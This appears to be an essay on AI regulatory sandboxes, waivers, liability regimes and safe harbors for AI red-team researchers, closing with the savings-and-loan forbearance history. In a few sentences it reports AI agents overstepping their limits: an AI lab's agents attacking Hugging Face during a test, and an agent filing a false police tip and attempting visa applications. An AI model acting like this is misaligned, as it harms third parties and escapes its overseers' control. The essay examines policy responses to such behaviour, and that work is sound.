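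Cruz's bill does address the unfairness. The American Prospect reports that the government would publish each waiver in the Federal Register, along with a streamlined application for anyone who wanted the same relief. A careful rival could then obtain the waiver too, but it would also have less reason to stay careful. Equal access might make competition fairer but leave developers across the industry less careful.

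The most convincing reply is that reputation and damages can preserve the incentive to invest in safety. Some customers will pay more for a product they trust, particularly businesses that would share the blame for a failure. If damages fully cover the harm, a developer that skimps on safeguards pays for it later, so it gains no lasting cost advantage that rivals must match. This reply is weaker for a developer that needs to raise money within months, because investors may see its release date long before they see its accident record.

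### Agencies that judge their own decisions

An agency that grants relief has a stake in how the test turns out. If the product harms people, critics will blame the officials who granted the relief, so those officials may prefer not to look for problems or publish them. A developer that expects this has less reason to fear revocation or bad publicity.

Kane and Yu describe something similar among thrift regulators. In their explanation, officials used forbearance to serve their own interests at the expense of the government's deposit insurer, FSLIC, while presenting it as an efficient way to nurse weak institutions back to health. Official measures of a troubled thrift's net worth differed from measures based on standard accounting or market values. The difference spared FSLIC from recording losses that the industry was already imposing on it, which "protected the reputations and careers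 of top officials". Delay also distorted the thrifts' own incentives and increased FSLIC's exposure to further losses. The accounting gap shows how officials could avoid recording losses, but it is weaker evidence of their motives, because an official who sincerely expected the thrifts to recover might have kept the same books.

The conflict of interest could be greater under Cruz's bill. The White House science office could overrule an agency's refusal to grant a waiver, and it would also report to Congress on the programme's progress. Even a director with no ties to the industry would therefore have to report on waivers that the office had approved after an agency had refused them. The American Prospect instead emphasises that Michael Kratsios, the office's director when Cruz introduced the bill, once worked for the technology investor Peter Thiel and favours deregulation.

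Outside review is the usual remedy, and Goodwin, although a critic of the bill, describes how it can work. For decades, Congress has let agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration waive their own rules. The agency head decides, rather than the White House, and the public can usually see the request and comment on it. Woodall wants a similar right to comment on the AI labs. But people who comment before a test cannot know what will go wrong during it. To find out, outsiders need the incident reports, or lawsuits that force the firm to disclose its records.

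Cato's example of a good sandbox is California's programme for driverless cars, which allowed companies to test a prohibited technology while officials monitored them. Cato expects such monitoring to give regulators evidence for reform. That is plausible, but an agency that wants a programme to succeed may judge the evidence poorly, so others need access to it too.

### What would count as evidence

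Each of the five arguments has consequences that researchers could look for, and so do the replies.

| Argument | If the argument is right | If the reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| Relief lowers the expected penalty | A firm spends less on safeguards, or has more accidents, after its relief begins | Firms with a reputation to protect, or large damages to fear, change little |
| Risky firms apply | Applicants have worse safety records than similar firms before they apply | Officials turn away the worst applicants |
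| Firms expect renewal | Officials renew relief whatever the firm's record, and firms put off complying | Firms with bad records lose relief, and the others prepare for the rule before it returns |
| Rivals cut back too | Firms without relief shorten their tests after a competitor obtains it | Those firms keep their safeguards and use them to win customers |
| Agencies hide failures | Courts, insurers or journalists find incidents that the agency left out | Official and outside counts roughly agree |

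If firms in a sandbox have more accidents than firms outside it, relief may have made them careless, or they may have been riskier from the start. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing applicants that officials narrowly accepted with those they narrowly refused, or by studying relief that a whole industry received without applying. If relief also leads competitors to cut their safeguards, accidents may rise in both groups, and comparing them will underestimate the damage.

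Incident counts can also mislead, because a sandbox that requires prompt reports may record more incidents than an ordinary market even if its participants are safer. The claim about hidden failures needs particular care, because critics could treat an agency's silence as proof of concealment. A fair test needs a count of accidents that neither the firm nor the agency controls.

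## The case that conditional relief improves safety

A firm keeps conditional relief only while it meets safety or reporting duties. Supporters of this approach also worry about hidden failures, but they can blame the penalties rather than the relief. A firm that expects a fine for every fault it admits has a reason not to look for faults, and relief could remove that reason. The conditions could then make the firm more careful than the ordinary rules do.

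Senator Cruz makes a simpler case in a speech that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, saying his bill would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, build, and compete" within guardrails. The committee's *WTAS* collects 22 statements of support, from Meta, Microsoft and others. Most are about innovation, red tape and American leadership, but a few mention safety. BSA, a software trade group, says sandboxes can help companies try out methods for evaluating AI, and the Coalition for Health AI hopes the bill will build trust that the technology is "safe and effective". The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, praises the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators", which is harder to reconcile with close supervision. Economic theory makes a stronger argument for safety than most of these endorsements do.

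### How penalties can discourage testing and reporting

Suppose a developer discovers during a test that its system has broken a rule, and the fine is $30m. If officials have a one-in-ten chance of finding out for themselves, staying silent costs the developer $3m on average, while reporting costs the full $30m. Doubling the fine for firms that conceal a breach raises the average cost of staying silent only to $6m. If the law instead waives the fine for firms that report promptly, reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

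However, a developer that can escape the fine by reporting a breach has less reason to prevent one. A regulator can limit this effect by reducing the fine for firms that report instead of waiving it. A $2m fine would still make reporting cheaper than silence. The regulator would also give up little deterrence, because the developer could already avoid the full fine nine times in ten, so its expected fine was only $3m.

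Lawsuits are harder to deal with, since a regulator's promise does not bind the people harmed. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models, whose safety provisions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign it recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may reassure their lawyers a little, but a claimant could still use the facts in the report. The code also notes that companies may lose or overwrite important information if they start collecting it only after an incident. If fear of lawsuits discourages record-keeping, a later investigation may be unable to recover the missing information.

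The same fear may discourage testing itself. The RISE Act and the Illinois bill would both withhold protection from a developer that acted recklessly, and a developer that found a fault and released the product anyway seems more reckless than one that never tested. Negligence law encourages testing, however, because a court can treat a failure to test as carelessness. The fear therefore probably most discourages unusual tests, which go beyond what a court would expect of a careful firm. Those tests may be the most informative for a new technology.

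### When an old rule blocks a safer product

Cruz's supporters put more weight on the problem of outdated rules. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. R Street argues that as rules pile up, they can undermine their own safety goals.

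Delay can also lead to deaths. Cruz has pointed to AI tools that help doctors diagnose strokes. If such a tool would prevent 50 deaths a year and cause five, a rule that kept it off the market for two years would result in a net 90 additional deaths, and few people would think to blame the rule. A conditional waiver could let hospitals use the tool while requiring a safeguard designed for it, such as a doctor's review of uncertain cases.

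The Deloitte figures are weak evidence that this happens often. A rule that nobody has changed may still work well, and the survey did not measure how many old rules obstruct AI. Businesses' requests to the White House are more revealing. As Kraus reports, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to exempt generative AI from its 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their quantitative models. Both rules may fit AI awkwardly, but each exists to catch bad decisions by a model or a lender. Relief from them would make customers safer only if something at least as good replaced them.

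Kraus similarly argues that driverless cars need "new standards, not no standards". Cruz's bill allows an agency to modify a rule as well as waive it, but does not favour modification. The safety argument for relief would be stronger if applicants had to propose a substitute for each protection they wanted to drop.

### What regulators learn from a trial

Regulators can shape a technology early on, before they know what it will do, but by the time they know, people depend on it and it is hard to change. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. A supervised trial is meant to give regulators some of that knowledge earlier. R Street compares this to trial and error in markets and wants legislators to see how a new approach to regulation works in practice before they adopt or reject it.

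In the cost model, the regulator does not know how much each level of spending on safeguards reduces the risk, so it cannot tell whether to require $1m or $3m. The developer may not know either. Both could learn this from a trial with honestly kept records, which could lead to a better rule for the whole industry.

Relief can also reward developers for taking part in trials. A developer that runs a careful trial bears the cost, while rivals and officials can use the results for free, so too few developers will volunteer without a reward. But the public benefits from this exchange only if others see the results, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* notes that regulators sometimes share their final reports only within government.

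The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes useful learning from pilots in Spain and Singapore. In December 2025 Spain's AI agency published guidance that drew on its sandbox pilot and turned the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems into practical steps. Singapore's pilot paired 17 companies using AI, from nine countries, with 16 specialist testing firms. One chatbot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote in Mandarin, a fault that a developer testing only in English would have missed.

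However, Singapore attracted participants with practical guidance and access to expert testers, so its success supports supervised testing more than waiving rules. Officials also don't always act on what they learn. The OECD reports that even South Korea, which has long experience with regulatory experiments, struggles to turn the results into better rules. CIPL (2025), a data-policy think tank, says sandboxes can support innovation while protecting fundamental rights to a high standard, but only "when implemented effectively".

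### Relief that a firm has to earn

A conditional safe harbor can also change what a developer spends on safeguards, even if it produces no new information. Suppose the law lifts both damages and fines, but only for a developer that spends $3m. In the running example, that developer bears only its own losses of $10m per incident, so its expected total cost is $3m plus 2% of $10m, or $3.2m. If it spends $1m, it gets no relief and its expected total cost is still $5.8m, so it spends the $3m.

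The developer would have spent $3m on care even with everything in force and no safe harbor, because that was already its cheapest choice, at a total expected cost of $5.4m. The safe harbor widens the cost gap between the two choices from $0.4m to $2.6m, which may help if the developer underestimates its risks. Otherwise, victims give up $1.6m in expected damages and get no extra care in return.

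The safe harbor has a larger effect when victims do not always sue. In the table below, the fine stays at $30m but the chance of a suit varies. Spending nothing is never the cheapest choice in these cases.

| Chance that victims sue | Cost at $1m, no relief | Cost at $3m, no relief | Cost at $3m, with relief | Effect of offering relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.8m | $5.4m | $3.2m | None: the developer spends $3m either way |
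| 50% | $4.2m | $4.6m | $3.2m | Spending rises from $1m to $3m |
| 5% | $2.8m | $3.9m | $3.2m | None: the developer spends $1m either way |

Immunity is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so if victims rarely sue, the developer has little to gain from the safe harbor and ignores it. Conditional immunity therefore works best where liability is too weak to produce the care regulators want but strong enough that developers want to escape it. Even there, the extra $2m is worth spending for society only if an incident would do more than $90m of harm to other people.

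The offer can work even if victims keep their claims. When they sue half the time, relief from the fine alone cuts the developer's total cost to $4.0m if it spends $3m, slightly less than the $4.2m total if it spends $1m.

Permission to operate can be a stronger reward than immunity. Consider a banned product whose trial would earn $5m before the costs of safeguards and incidents. A regulator could allow the trial only if the developer spends $3m on safeguards. Even with a 5% chance of a suit and no relief from damages or fines for an incident, the developer would still clear about $1.1m, so it would accept. This is perhaps the supporters' best argument, but it applies only to products that need a licence or an exemption before anyone can use them, such as an AI system that renews prescriptions. Most AI products need no such permission, so regulators have less to offer their developers.

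### A standard that is too low, or that nobody checks

Once a developer has met the safe harbor's standard, it has little reason to do more. For example, another $1m of safeguards might cut the chance of an incident from 2% to 1%. Without the safe harbor, they would save the developer $1.2m in expected costs, so it would spend the money. Inside the safe harbor, they would save it only $0.1m, so it would stop at $3m.

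Setting the standard too low does more damage than setting it too high. If $1m of spending were enough to earn full relief, the developer's cost at that level would be $1.4m, and it would cut its spending from $3m to $1m. The expected harm to other people would double, from $1.6m to $3.2m. If the standard is too high, the developer may turn down the offer and remain fully liable. The OECD mentions that very strict requirements in Korea can put firms, especially small ones, off joining a sandbox. Regulators then get less information, but the firms that stay out keep their ordinary incentives.

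Standards for AI are likely to become too low over time, because both the risks and the available safeguards change quickly. R Street's complaint that agencies rarely update their rules applies equally to the conditions of a safe harbor. An expiry date would help if officials reconsider the conditions before renewing the relief.

A developer might also spend $1m and claim to have spent $3m. If nobody checks, this costs it $1.4m, compared with $3.2m for complying. If officials investigate after an incident and withdraw the relief when they find a shortfall, complying is cheaper only if the developer expects them to find it at least 41% of the time. Spending is also a poor measure of safety, so officials would need to judge whether the safeguards work.

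That takes expertise many regulators lack. Ahern identifies building capacity as one of the main challenges for EU countries setting up AI sandboxes, and the OECD says regulators often lack the technical or project-management skills to supervise complex systems. Israel has responded with a fund that gives money, legal advice and mentoring to regulators that launch sandboxes. Such support may do more for safety than the relief itself, because if nobody can check the conditions, the relief only reduces what developers pay for an accident.

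### A safe harbor for people who look for flaws

One proposal instead uses conditional relief to protect outside researchers who test AI products. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that companies' terms of service discourage this work. The terms typically forbid jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries one. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator could reproduce existing works.

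Researchers also feared lawsuits under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections. According to Longpre and colleagues, some delayed their work or shared results only with close contacts. Others had reason to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone the risk had deterred from safety research entirely, so it cannot show how common the problem was.

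"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) asks AI companies to make two commitments. The first, a "legal safe harbor", is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and usually keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. The second, a "technical safe harbor", would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

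Abuse of the legal promise is easier to prevent, because a court can examine what the researcher did before deciding whether the protection applies. Protecting accounts is riskier because a company has to decide whether to block someone while the activity is still going on. If it mistakes an attacker for a researcher, a later review may come too late.

Neither commitment would excuse a developer for harm that its product causes. Both would probably make developers more careful, because a flaw that an outsider may find and publish is more likely to drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. In the cost model, this raises the cost of carelessness. So it would be a mistake to cite support for this safe harbor as support for developer immunity.

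OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), noting that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. Progress was slow, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models that many AI products are built on, offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

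The European Commission released the EU's Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code goes further than most company policies. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who meet five conditions, which resemble those of the 2024 proposal. Companies can normally delay publication of a flaw by at most 30 business days. They must also give some evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. But companies choose these evaluators using criteria they publish, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect anyone who followed the rules.

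A voluntary American scheme followed in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a safe harbor for its customers to adopt. Customers that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support a researcher whom a third party sues. The scheme fills a gap in a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer explained in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

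The largest developers still controlled much of this work when HackerOne launched its scheme. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selected the members of its own network of outside testers and assigned their projects, and that some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to coordinate the timing with the company. Researchers who find a flaw may also struggle to tell everyone who needs to know, because efforts to catalogue AI flaws and incidents "remain fragmented", according to *FLARE-AI* (2026).

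## The case for waiving rules while keeping liability for harm

A regulator that grants relief on conditions has to judge whether a developer's safeguards work. Officials would need less expertise if they suspended a rule for the length of a trial and left the developer to pay for any damage. A developer that expects to pay in full has a reason to choose good safeguards, even if officials don't know what those are.

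### When liability can do the work of a rule

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that liability has the advantage when a firm understands its risks better than officials do, and that regulation has the advantage when the firm could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability can also cost less to run if accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check every firm.

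To see why knowledge matters, suppose developers A, B and C each have the spending choices from the earlier example. The chance of an incident is 10% if a developer spends nothing on safeguards, 4% if it spends $1m and 2% if it spends $3m. An incident would do $10m of harm in A's trial, $50m in B's and $300m in C's, all of it to others. The regulator knows only that the average harm is $120m, so the best single rule it can write requires every developer to spend $3m.

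| Regime | A spends | B spends | C spends | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for everyone, no liability | $3m | $3m | $3m | $16.2m |
| Liability, and all three can pay | $0 | $1m | $3m | $13.0m |
| Liability, but each is worth only $50m | $0 | $1m | $1m | $17.0m |

Liability works better than the rule when everyone can pay for the harm they cause, because A and B stop buying safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent. But if C, which runs the most dangerous trial, cannot pay, the rule works better.

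The formal version of this argument gives only limited support to waivers. Shavell finds that liability alone is best only if victims are certain to sue and firms can pay for all the harm. If liability falls somewhat short of that, the best policy keeps a safety standard but sets it lower than it would be without liability. If liability falls far short, the standard should be as strict as it would be without liability. So a regulator that trusts the courts has good reason to relax a rule, but seldom to suspend it.

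Officials may also know about dangers that developers do not. For example, a government might have secret intelligence about how attackers plan to misuse a type of AI system. Developers that underestimated the danger would spend too little on safety even if they could pay for all the harm, and a rule could correct their mistake.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $50m runs a trial that could cause $1bn of harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a firm in this position treats the harm as if it were $50m, because it cannot lose more than it has. With the same spending choices, the developer's cheapest option is to spend $1m on safeguards. Spending another $2m would reduce the expected harm from $40m to $20m but save the developer only $1m in expected damages.

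The developer may also run a trial that should not happen. Its own expected cost is $3m ($1m for safeguards plus a 4% chance of losing $50m), so it would run a trial that earned it $5m despite $40m of expected harm. A safety rule would not fully solve this problem. If the rule forced the developer to spend $3m on safeguards, its expected cost would be $4m and it would still run the trial, with $20m of expected harm.

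Negligence law reduces the problem, as Shavell also shows, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts expected $3m of safeguards, any developer worth more than $50m would find it cheaper to spend the $3m than to risk its assets. Under strict liability, a developer would spend that much only if it were worth more than $100m.

Some possible losses are too large for almost any company to cover. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars or more (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

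### Insurance and bonds

A developer worth $50m has little reason to insure itself against $1bn of harm, because about 95% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. Supporters of liability therefore often want insurance to be compulsory.

Compulsory cover works well if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. A fair premium for $1bn of cover would be $40m with $1m of safeguards and $20m with $3m, so spending an extra $2m on safeguards would cut the developer's premium by $20m. The developer would also abandon the trial that earns only $5m, as it should.

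If the insurer cannot see the safeguards, compulsory cover can leave the developer less careful than it would be uninsured, because it no longer risks its own $50m. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200m that must carry $1bn of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company may skimp on training, because it no longer risks the $200m it could lose without insurance. An AI insurer might also struggle to tell how carefully a developer's staff read test logs.

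A bond avoids this difficulty. The developer deposits money before the trial and loses it if the trial does harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studies a similar rule, which allows only firms with a certain level of assets to carry out a risky activity. Such a rule can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, because the firm's own money stays at risk. In the example, a developer with a little over $100m at stake would spend $3m on safeguards, so a bond of that size could improve its behaviour while covering only about a tenth of the possible harm. A developer worth $50m would have to raise the rest of the bond from investors, who would then have a reason to ask about its safeguards.

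However, a bond can keep out firms that ought to take part. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring owners to hold $2m would exclude some who could easily pay for the risk they create. An insurance requirement would exclude fewer of them, since the premium depends on the expected loss, not the worst case.

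Requiring developers to hold enough money or insurance to pay for harm would be a new rule. Officials would no longer need to specify safeguards, but they would still have to estimate how much harm a trial might do and turn away developers that couldn't meet the requirement.

### Compensation from the state

A government could instead pay the victims. *Who Foots the Bill?*, a 2025 conference paper by Tran, compares five sandboxes that admit AI products. Participating firms remain liable in the EU, British, Utah and Saudi programmes, while Brazil's guidance leaves it unclear who should pay. None of the five governments explicitly accepts liability, and Utah expressly refuses it.

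Tran proposes a publicly funded scheme for people harmed in AI sandboxes. Claimants would have to show that the AI system caused their injury, but not that anyone was at fault. Tran justifies the scheme partly on the grounds that the state helps create the risk when it designs and supervises the trial. Tran also expects developers to be more open about incidents if they fear lawsuits less, and thinks regulators could use records of claims to identify the kinds of system that repeatedly cause harm.

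The model is the no-fault vaccine compensation scheme that the United States set up in 1986 to protect supply. By 1984, lawsuits had left only one American manufacturer of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Tran concedes that the AI argument is mainly conceptual and that liability rules "have not yet demonstrably impeded innovation" in AI. This weakens the comparison, because the vaccine scheme responded to a market that was already collapsing.

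Paying victims and deterring carelessness are separate aims, as Tran points out, and a fund that pays victims may weaken deterrence. If the state pays instead of the developer, the developer's costs are the same as under a liability shield, although victims are much better off. Tran wants the fund to operate alongside strict liability, but also to relieve small firms of that liability's "potentially prohibitive burdens". To do both, the fund might pay victims quickly and then recover the money from careless developers, or charge higher contributions for riskier trials. Tran leaves these details to each country.

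### Postponing liability until after the test

Jon Truby of Qatar University and several co-authors propose letting developers test products in a supervised sandbox without liability, according to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*. Strict liability would apply only after successful testing. They argue that imposing it from the start would amount to a ban on developing some systems that are hard to test.

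This proposal is almost the opposite of keeping liability during a trial. As in the original example, a developer shielded from damages and fines would spend nothing on safeguards unless its supervisors insisted. But it would have good reason to look for faults, because any it missed could lead to full damages after release. The proposal therefore makes most sense for closed tests, where few outsiders can be hurt. In a trial with patients or customers, those people would bear the losses while the developer learned. Truby and his co-authors acknowledge that their model draws on financial sandboxes and may need more research before regulators apply it widely to AI.

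### Proving fault and dividing the blame

A waiver can weaken the liability that is supposed to replace the rule, since negligence claims often rest on a breach of a safety rule. Tran adds that a court might take the regulator's permission as a sign that the firm's conduct was acceptable. The opacity of AI systems weakens liability further, because even a developer may be unable to explain why its system did something harmful.

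Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts can often manage without such an explanation. She argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. This helps when the error is obvious, but less when, for example, a lender's AI model turns down an applicant who might have been refused anyway.

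Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to show that the system caused the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts were unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they saw AI as socially useful. Legislators could require developers to accept strict liability for the trial as a condition of a waiver. This might also discourage the riskiest applicants, if they had enough money to lose. In Europe, a new product liability directive, due to take effect in December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective AI software.

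Several firms may share the blame when an AI agent causes harm, because the agent may depend on one company's model, another's cloud service and a third's modifications, as well as a user's instructions. If an incident would do $120m of harm, a developer that expects to pay for all of it might spend $3m on safeguards, while one that expects to pay half might spend only $1m. The other firms might make up the difference if they could reduce the risk as cheaply, but often only the developer can change the model. Lior says the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though firms that deploy their models may deserve a share.

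Insurers might also refuse to cover AI trials, or exclude the largest losses. Compulsory insurance would then prevent any developer that could not pay for the harm from its own funds from running a trial. Doctronic's malpractice policy in Utah suggests that cover is available for some narrow medical uses, but insurers would find it much harder to price a trial of a general-purpose agent, which could fail in many more ways.

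Full liability may keep small firms out even when insurance is available. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, warns that special liability rules for AI would favour well-resourced organisations over start-ups. The International Center for Law and Economics similarly complains that small firms struggle to absorb the fixed costs of legal review and paperwork that regulation imposes. A waiver combined with compulsory insurance may therefore just replace one barrier with another. Some of this exclusion is desirable, since a trial probably does society more harm than good if the firm cannot pay a fair premium from its own funds or the trial's expected earnings.

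Unpredictable courts are a more general problem. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of litigation discourages useful activity as well as harmful activity. They suggest that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. This resembles the safe harbors discussed earlier, and it implies keeping the rules and relaxing liability. Their argument is strongest for products whose large public benefits the developer cannot charge for, because fear of lawsuits may then stop the developer from offering them.

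### The American debate in 2026

The Trump administration has moved towards relying on liability, though not consistently. According to The Fulcrum, its March 2026 AI policy framework proposed that developers should not be responsible when others misuse their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The law firm Proskauer called the first proposal "something like a liability shield" in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. In September, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI laboratories a liability shield, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

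The two positions are compatible if developers answer for their own conduct but not for their customers'. Internal tests are the easiest case, because no customer is involved. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Bessent called the attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". Responsibility is harder to assign once customers direct the agents. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for the damage or how careful a developer must be.

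Existing law may also leave gaps. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A victim might still sue for negligence, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done.

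Two proposals in Congress would fill the gap differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Hawley–Murphy approach may have more influence on a developer that cannot pay for all the harm, because the developer could avoid liability by taking reasonable care. Trahan's is simpler for victims and suits large developers that can pay. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, cautions that strict liability might not work and could hold back open-source AI, whose developers often have little control over how others use their models.

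Administration officials have been much less willing to create new regulators. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in May that nobody there wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). But liability works only if victims find out who harmed them. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's agents submitted a false police tip and attempted visa applications, and that Anthropic told the governments concerned only months later. On October 9 the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose such incidents immediately. A policy that relies on lawsuits therefore still seems to need at least one rule, a duty to report.

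In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would go further, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design against catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. Shavell's theory supports such a power for harms that no developer could pay for, but blocking a release would not by itself prevent harm during earlier testing.

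## What forbearance for savings and loans cost

In the 1980s American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations, or thrifts, stay in business. They relaxed a rule that required each thrift to hold a minimum amount of capital, which is its assets minus what it owes. Owners lose their capital before anyone else loses money, so a capital rule works much like the bonds and minimum-asset rules discussed above. Once a thrift had no capital left, further losses fell on the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which guaranteed its deposits, and eventually on taxpayers.

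### How rising interest rates made thrifts insolvent

Thrifts took deposits that savers could soon move elsewhere and made home loans at rates fixed for many years. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve committed itself to reducing inflation, and interest rates climbed until three-month Treasury bills paid 16.3% in May 1981. Thrifts had to pay savers more, but their old mortgages still earned the old rates. A thrift that had lent $100,000 at 8% and now paid 10% on the deposits behind the loan lost $2,000 a year on it.

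The mortgages also lost value, because no buyer would pay full price for a loan that earned less than a new one. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, gives an example in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, where a $100,000 mortgage at 8% might be worth only $80,000 at market rates. The thrift still owed its depositors $100,000, but its accounts normally recorded the mortgage at its original value, so the $20,000 loss did not appear unless the thrift sold the loan.

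Even by these flattering accounts, the industry lost $4.6bn in 1981 and $4.1bn in 1982. Its tangible capital, which leaves out goodwill and similar items, fell from 5.3% of assets to 0.5% in two years. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220bn of assets were insolvent. A national commission later estimated that closing them early in 1983 would have cost about $25bn, but FSLIC had only $6.3bn. According to *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993), the economist Edward Kane put the loss facing FSLIC at $100bn as early as 1982, and a former chairman of the thrifts' regulator later endorsed that figure.

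Officials therefore could not have closed every insolvent thrift without asking Congress for money, and the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem. The Treasury preferred promissory notes, which did not immediately increase the federal deficit. Many officials also believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Kane and Yu describe forbearance as a gamble that growth and good luck would rescue the thrifts if regulators gave them time.

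Interest rates did fall, but thrifts stood to gain less from a fall than they had lost from the rise. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, explain that homeowners kept their low-rate mortgages when rates rose but could repay high-rate ones early and refinance when rates fell, so thrifts lost their best loans.

### The relief, one measure at a time

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts and ran FSLIC, first lowered the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. Two older concessions reduced the real requirement further. Under one, the Board applied the percentage to a thrift's average deposits over five years, which favoured fast growth. If deposits rose in equal steps from $100m to $500m, the average was $300m and the thrift needed $9m in capital, or 1.8% of its current deposits.

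New thrifts also had 20 years to reach the full 3% requirement. In the first year they needed only a twentieth of that, or 0.15%, so an owner who put in $2m could build a thrift with $1.3bn of assets by the end of that year.

Regulators then loosened the accounting rules. From September 1981, a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years. If it lost $20,000, it could record $2,000 of the loss in the first year and list the other $18,000 as an asset. From late 1982, a thrift could also count a rise in the appraised value of its own offices as capital.

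The treatment of goodwill probably had the largest effect. When a healthier thrift took over an insolvent one, it might acquire mortgages worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000. It recorded the $20,000 difference as an asset called supervisory goodwill, which the Board let it count as capital. This spared FSLIC from paying the buyer to cover the shortfall.

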